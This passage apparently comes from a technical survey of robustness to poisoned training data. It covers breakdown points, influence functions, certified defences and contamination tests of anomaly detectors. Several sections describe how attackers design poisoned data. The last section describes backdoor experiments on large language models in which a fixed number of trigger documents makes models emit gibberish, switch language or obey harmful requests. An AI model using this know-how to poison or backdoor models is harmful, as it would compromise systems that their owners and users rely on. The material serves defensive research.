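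This is a clear improvement for a classifier, because it ignores the length of w and gives the worst score to the worst outcome.

The assumption that all directions are equally likely is harder to defend. Traffic volumes are never negative, so with two links every measurement lies in a quarter of the plane. Suppose a classifier flags a slot when link B carries more than link A, which puts its boundary at 45 degrees. If B normally carries between 58% and 84% as much as A, legitimate slots lie between about 30 and 40 degrees. Turning the boundary by 36 degrees scores 0.2 in either direction, but turning it up to 81 degrees lets nearly every attack on link B through and raises no false alarms, while turning it down to 9 degrees flags every legitimate slot.

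The owner could replace the uniform distribution with the real traffic, but the average would still hide targeted attacks. If the planned flood lies 5 degrees beyond the boundary, turning the boundary by slightly more than 5 degrees lets the flood through every time, even though the score is only 0.03. The angle formula also applies only to boundaries through the origin. A detector with a threshold needs a different formula, which depends on how the traffic is distributed in size as well as in direction.

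### Detectors on links with limited capacity

The same objection applies to traffic detectors. The earlier link carries at most 375 gigabytes in five minutes, so the mean of a week's measurements always lies between 0 and 375. By the strict definition, the mean never breaks down, and its influence function is also bounded.

Suppose the honest volumes on this link are normally distributed with a mean of 10 gigabytes and a standard deviation of 3. One detector sets its threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations, and the other sets it at the median plus three rescaled MADs. The attacker saturates some of the 2,016 slots in the training week, and the owner does not filter the data.

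| Saturated slots | Threshold from mean and standard deviation (GB) | Threshold from median and MAD (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 36.2 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 122.5 | 19.1 |
| 101 | 267.3 | 19.8 |
| 202 | 375.5 | 20.7 |

One saturated slot is enough to hide a 30-gigabyte flood from the first detector. With 202 saturated slots, about 10% of the week, the detector's threshold exceeds the link's capacity, so it can never flag anything again, even though all its parameters are still finite.

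The influence is bounded for both detectors, but its size is very different, and an owner who checks only whether it is finite will miss this. At full capacity, the influence on the first threshold is about 67,000 gigabytes per unit of contamination, while the largest influence on the second is about 14.

### The breakdown function

Hiding a 30-gigabyte flood on this link requires raising the threshold by 11 gigabytes. Contaminating one slot is enough to do this to the first detector. The second detector requires contaminating about 32% of the slots in the gross-error model, although its breakdown point is 50%.

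Goibert and colleagues use a general form of this question, which they call the breakdown function. For a statistic T, a clean distribution p and a shift δ,

ε*(δ) = inf { ε > 0 : sup_q d(T(p), T(q)) ≥ δ },

where q ranges over all distributions within a total variation distance ε of p. The attacker may thus remove a share ε of the clean data and put anything in its place. The function d measures how different two results are. Setting δ to infinity gives the ordinary breakdown point, and reading the maximum bias curve backwards gives the breakdown function for a centre.

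Goibert and colleagues study rankings, where the distance d between two rankings is the share of pairs of items that they put in opposite order, so d never exceeds 1. The consensus is the ranking with the smallest average distance to everyone's rankings.

Suppose 51% of people rank four items A, B, C, D and the other 49% rank them B, A, C, D. The consensus is A, B, C, D. A seller who wants B first needs to change only slightly more than 1% of the rankings, which reverses one of the six pairs. Reversing a second pair takes about half of the rankings, because everyone agrees on the order of the other five. The breakdown function therefore jumps from about 1% to about 50%, and neither figure alone is a good description of how robust the consensus is.

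Goibert and colleagues found the same weakness when nearly all the rankings were one of two that differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. They compare it to the way fake reviews can easily lift a product above its close competitors. Their remedy is to allow ties in the consensus. An algorithm merges similar items into one group, and in their experiments this made the consensus harder to attack without making it less accurate.

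How useful the breakdown function is for decisions depends on the choice of d. If d is the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree, ε*(0.2) is the smallest contamination that can change a fifth of the decisions. For a linear classifier through the origin, with all input directions equally likely, this means turning the boundary by 36 degrees. If d is the rise in the false negative rate for one kind of flood, the function also covers a targeted attack. Using the function still requires choosing d and finding the worst q, and for most detectors no formula gives the worst q.

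### Breakdown points for neural networks

A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, adapted the breakdown point to networks that predict a number. His version is the smallest share of training examples an attacker must alter to be able to make the weights arbitrarily large at some point in training.

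The definition allows training to run forever. Many training methods limit the size of each step, so if training stopped after a fixed number of steps, the weights could not become infinite. Werner argues that such a network would seem robust only because its owner stopped training early, and that by the same reasoning any algorithm would be robust if it stopped right after it started.

Werner concludes that altering one response out of n is enough to break a network if the network's output and loss are unbounded, the influence of a response does not fade as it becomes more extreme, and training averages over all the examples. With the squared loss, this is straightforward because one huge response produces a huge first step. He says it also holds for Huber's loss and for training with steps of limited size, because the bad response keeps pushing in the same direction at every step.

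That part of the proof leaves out the clean examples, which counteract the effect of the bad response. The simplest network has one adjustable number and predicts it for every input. Trained with Huber's loss, it returns Huber's estimate of the centre, which has a breakdown point of one half. Werner's conclusion is more plausible for a network flexible enough to fit the bad response without changing its predictions elsewhere, because the clean examples then do not counteract it. But then the weights can become enormous while nearly all the predictions stay correct.

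Trimming raises the breakdown point. If each training step averages only the h smallest of the n gradients (how each example would change the weights), Werner puts the breakdown point at (n − h + 1)/n. With 1,000 examples and the 250 largest gradients discarded, the breakdown point is 25.1%. His simulations generally supported using robust losses.

Werner also describes how trimming can backfire against an attacker who can watch training and change his examples as it proceeds. Suppose the attacker controls half of the examples, and the method discards the half with the largest losses. He keeps his responses slightly above the network's current predictions, so his examples always have the smallest losses. The method then discards all the honest examples, and he can move the weights as far as he likes. If he had to fix his examples before training, the same method would tolerate his controlling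 half of them.

Altered inputs are harder to analyse than altered responses. Werner shows that one extreme input can be enough to cause breakdown under certain conditions on the initial weights. In other cases, it pushes part of the network into a flat region where it has no effect, at least for a while. He does not give a full analysis.

The size of the weights is an especially poor guide to a neural network's decisions. Many networks use units that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If all the weights and offsets feeding a layer of these units are multiplied by a million, and the weights leaving it are divided by a million, the network's predictions stay the same. The breakdown function avoids this problem if d compares predictions, but computing it exactly would require finding the worst poisoned training set of each size and retraining the network on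 it.

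## Influence estimates, certificates and contamination tests for later models

Researchers have found ways to study a model's tolerance to poisoned data that take less computation than an exact search for the worst case. Some methods estimate how much each training point affects a finished model, some prove how many points an attacker must alter to change a prediction, and others contaminate the data and measure the damage.

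### The influence of one training point on a trained model

Christmann and Steinwart had bounded the influence that any training example could have on a classifier. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the influence of each actual example on a particular trained model. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training points, and let ε be a small extra weight given to one point z.

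1. At θ̂ the gradient of the average loss (its rate of change with respect to each parameter) is zero.
2. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z, θ̂) to the gradient, where L(z, θ̂) is the loss on z, so θ̂ no longer minimises the loss.
3. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.
4. The new minimum is where these two changes cancel, at Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

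Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the parameters, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). For the mean, the loss is (x − θ)²/2, with gradient θ − x and Hessian 1, so the formula gives the classical influence function, x − θ.

Koh and Liang also convert the change in parameters into a change in the loss on one test input:

influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This partly answers the objection that a parameter can shift without changing any decision, because the test input can be the flood the owner wants to detect.

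The formula is exact as a derivative if the average loss is smooth and strictly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and training has reached the minimum. Deleting a point means setting ε to −1/n, which is small but not infinitesimal, so the estimate is approximate. For the mean of 2,016 measurements, the estimated effect of a deletion is too small by one part in 2,016. Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They deleted the 500 most influential images one at a time, retraining the model after each deletion, and the estimates closely matched the actual changes in test loss.

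A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, so a large network's Hessian is too big to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by approximating H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) using only products of the Hessian with vectors. They do this once for each test input. Computing the influence of each training point then takes one gradient and one dot product.

Deep networks violate the assumptions behind the influence estimate because their loss has many minima and training often stops before reaching one, so the loss surface around θ̂ may curve downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a small convolutional network that had not converged. They had to add a damping term to the Hessian, and the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, so the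 result is weak evidence about networks with millions or billions.

The estimate also failed on a support vector machine with the ordinary hinge loss. The second derivative of that loss is zero on both sides of its corner, so the Hessian does not reflect how close an example is to the corner, and the formula greatly overestimated the influence. Replacing the hinge with a smooth curve in the calculation raised the correlation to 0.95.

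Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) that the random seed used to train a deep network can significantly change a training point's influence, which would be a problem even for a perfect estimator. They also write that finding one point's exact effect on a multilayer network is NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

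### Finding harmful training points

Influence estimates can trace a model's mistakes to the training data that caused them. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the 24 children in the data had returned, and Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influences for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

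*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the same estimate to language models. A positive score means that deleting the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that deleting the example would raise it.

Koh and Liang tested whether influence estimates can help find wrong labels by flipping the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails. They then ranked the emails by each email's estimated influence on its own loss, which requires no test data, and simulated a person checking them in that order. This repaired the data with fewer checks than ranking by training loss or checking at random.

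Influence estimates are better at revealing random mistakes than coordinated poison. Suppose a filter trained with squared loss has a weight w for a word that appears only in 20 identical poisoned emails, and ignore all other words. The poison pulls w towards 1, and a penalty equivalent to one email pulls it towards 0. The filter minimises 20(1 − w)² + w², which gives w = 20/21, or about 0.95. Deleting one of the emails lowers w by only about 0.002, because the other 19 still pull it towards 1. The influence estimates for all 20 add up to about 0.045, but deleting all 20 lowers w by 0.95.

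Each of the 20 emails also has less than a thousandth of the influence on its own loss that it would have if it were the only one, so they would rank near the bottom. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain in their survey that related training points can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the estimate for groups. For linear models, this brought the estimates closer to the true effect of removing a group.

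### Influence estimates in the attacker's hands

An attacker can use the same derivatives to design poisoned training data. Koh and Liang tested this on a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, training only the last layer. Each attack made changes too small to see in the training images, with the aim of reversing the prediction for a single test image. Altering one of the 1,800 training images (about 0.06%) succeeded for 57% of the 591 test images, and altering ten (about 0.6%) succeeded for all but one.

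Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, gave the attacker the broader goal of raising a classifier's average error even if the owner cleans the data first. In their experiments, the owner deletes the most suspicious 5% of each class before training. They judged each attack by its result against the most effective of five cleaning methods.

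Their attack based on influence estimates raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 13% when they added poisoned emails equal to 1% of the number of clean ones, and to about 21% at 3%. It had almost no effect on images of the digits 1 and 7. It was too slow to run on a larger set of film reviews, but their other attacks, which replace the influence calculation with faster approximations, raised the error on those reviews from 12% to 29% with 3% poison.

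The attacks got past the cleaning methods partly because the poisoned points sat close together. A method that flags isolated points will miss a point with several near neighbours, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. One of the five methods was a subspace filter similar to the PCA detector, and removing it would not have made the attacks more effective.

Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on regularisation, because they found that increasing it can make the classifier easier to attack. Under the bound for kernel classifiers, a larger λ reduces the influence of every example. But it also makes the model less able to fit a few poisoned points separately from the rest, so the model may fit them at the expense of clean data.

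### Certificates for single predictions

Unlike influence estimates, certificates prove that a particular prediction cannot change unless an attacker alters more than a stated number of training points, which makes them closer to the breakdown point. Hammoudeh and Lowd build such a certificate from the median in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022).

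The owner divides the training data into disjoint parts with a fixed rule that looks only at the point itself, trains a separate model on each part, and takes the median of their predictions. Suppose there are 101 models and 70 of them predict a value below some limit. The median is the 51st value in order, so it stays below the limit as long as at least 51 models do. The attacker has to push 20 of the 70 over the limit. Adding or deleting one training point affects only one model, so he needs at least 20 such changes, and the prediction is safe against any 19. In general, with T models (T odd) and m of them below the limit, the number of changes the prediction can withstand is

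R = m − (T + 1)/2.

Replacing a point counts as two changes, because the old point may have been in one model's data and the new one in another's. Ten replacements could therefore be enough in this example.

The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the data or the kind of model, so it also covers neural networks. It is this general because it assumes the worst, that one changed training point can make a model predict anything. Hammoudeh and Lowd improve on this when they can show that a model needs more than one change to cross the limit. If each of the 70 models needs at least two, the attacker needs 40 changes instead of 20.

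The median of the 101 predictions has a breakdown point of one half, but the tolerated fraction of the training data is much smaller. If each model learns from 100 points, 20 changes are about 0.2% of the data, and even a unanimous prediction is certified only against 50 changes, or about 0.5%. With 1,000 points per model, the same counts are about 0.02% and 0.05%. Extra data raise these counts only if the owner also trains more models, which leaves each model with fewer points than if the number of models had stayed the same.

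Hammoudeh and Lowd report guaranteeing up to 50% of test predictions when an attacker corrupts 1% of the training set, and up to 30% at 4%. These are the best results across their data sets, and part of the evaluation considers only an attacker who deletes points. The method could not prove the remaining predictions safe, but they may still be.

A traffic detector could use the same construction. With 101 detectors, each would learn from about 20 of the week's 2,016 slots, and the owner would flag a flood if the median anomaly score was above a limit. If 70 detectors score the flood above the limit, and each slot is assigned to a detector by its time, the attacker must rewrite at least 20 slots to hide it, which is an hour and forty minutes of traffic. This guarantee protects against an attacker who controls only a few slots. It does not cover Nelson's attacker, who sends chaff in about half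 of the slots, roughly fifty times that minimum, even if he adds very little to each.

### A bound on the average loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had earlier proved a different kind of guarantee, which limits a classifier's average loss. Their owner first discards every training point outside some accepted region and then trains on the rest. Let ε be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. For any parameters θ, define

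U(θ) = average clean loss at θ + ε × (largest loss at θ of any point in the accepted region).

Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training minimizes that total, so it is no larger than the total at any other θ, which is at most U(θ). The owner can therefore use the minimum of U as the bound. The calculation also produces a candidate attack, and if the attack's damage is close to the bound, the bound is nearly as tight as it can be.

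The bound on test loss is approximate. It assumes that the clean training data resemble the test data closely enough and that discarding outliers does not remove important clean points. The calculation also starts from a clean data set, so an owner whose data may already be poisoned cannot apply it directly.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. With 30% poison, they certified an error of at most 7% on the digits 1 and 7 and 10% on dogs and fish, and none of the attacks they tried produced an error above 4%. They then had the filter estimate the centres from the poisoned data, as a real owner would have to. This defence still worked on both data sets with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the attacker could shift the filter by moving the estimated centres, which raised the error on the digits to 40%. The filter was vulnerable because it used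 the mean of each class as its centre, and the mean is sensitive to outliers.

The two guarantees are useful against different attackers. An average error of 7% doesn't guarantee that the classifier will get a particular flood right, because that flood could be among the inputs it gets wrong every time. Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificate covers a single input, so the owner would have to compute it for many inputs to assess the overall damage.

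### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

Most anomaly detectors have no known useful certificate, so researchers test them directly. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. Each record contains 44 sensor and control readings, and the detectors learn only from normal records.

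The experiments contaminated the training data in three ways: by adding randomly chosen attack records, by adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, or by adding random noise to some of the normal records. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set. Adding 10% more records gives a contamination fraction of 9.1%, because the added records enlarge the set.

The main score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The last column below is the clean score minus the largest loss.

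| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (neural network for sequences) | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder (neural network) | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
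| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histograms | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

Ozbek and colleagues conclude that performance on clean data does not predict robustness. In this table, the five detectors with the best clean scores lost the most. Several of them collapsed at the lowest level of contamination. With 1% random attack records, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335.

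That detector scores a record by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record, so five similar attack records in the training data are enough to make an attack look normal, however many normal records there are. PCA and the histograms summarise the whole training set, so a few attack records change the summary only slightly. The test may exaggerate the difference, because Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random for all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder. Neighbouring records from one attack could therefore end up in both the training and the test data.

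The breakdown point would have been a poor predictor of these results. The minimum covariance determinant, a classical robust estimator that fits the most tightly packed part of the data, can have a breakdown point as high as one half. Ordinary PCA has a breakdown point of zero, yet it lost about a third as much as the minimum covariance determinant and scored better throughout. These results are consistent with Nelson's finding that chaff can ruin PCA, because his attacker shaped the chaff to turn PCA's directions, whereas Ozbek and colleagues added recorded attacks and did not look for the worst case.

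A small loss from contamination is not enough to recommend a detector. The isolation forest lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attacks even when trained on clean data, and PCA missed 31%.

Ozbek and colleagues reset each detector's threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks, so the contamination could not distort the threshold. Many real owners lack such data. A threshold set at a high percentile of the training scores would have been much easier to damage, because about 1% of bad data can break it. The random noise had little effect, but they tested it at only one strength.

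### A fixed number of documents

Many defences need to be told what fraction of the data is bad, but an owner seldom knows this. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that most robust anomaly detectors need the exact contamination ratio to set their thresholds. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) criticise regression defences for the same reliance, and add that a wrong guess can harm a model whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

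For some attacks, the fraction of poisoned data is also the wrong quantity to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in large language models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and repeated each setting three times, for 72 models in all.

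The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Clean training text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of the larger models' training data.

| Model size | Clean training text | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
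| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

A tolerance measured on a small model and stated as a fraction of training text would be misleading for a large one. The smallest model withstood 100 poisoned documents, about 0.0014% of its training text. The same fraction of the largest model's text is more than 2,100 documents, over eight times as many as the attack needs.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same when they fine-tuned chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

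Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean data by learning from fewer examples. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so clean documents hardly teach the model what to do after it. Similarly, with 20 poisoned emails and a penalty equivalent to one, the word that appears only in those emails has a weight of 0.95 whether the filter learns from a thousand other emails or a million. An attacker who wants to move the median of a link's traffic lacks this advantage, because every honest measurement makes the median harder to move, and doubling the honest data doubles the number of bad measurements he needs.

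In the experiments, which used models of up to 13 billion parameters, the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same while the clean data grew more than twentyfold. The experiments do not establish that 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. An owner should therefore state the tolerance to a backdoor as a number of documents, together with the trigger behaviour and training procedure used in the test.
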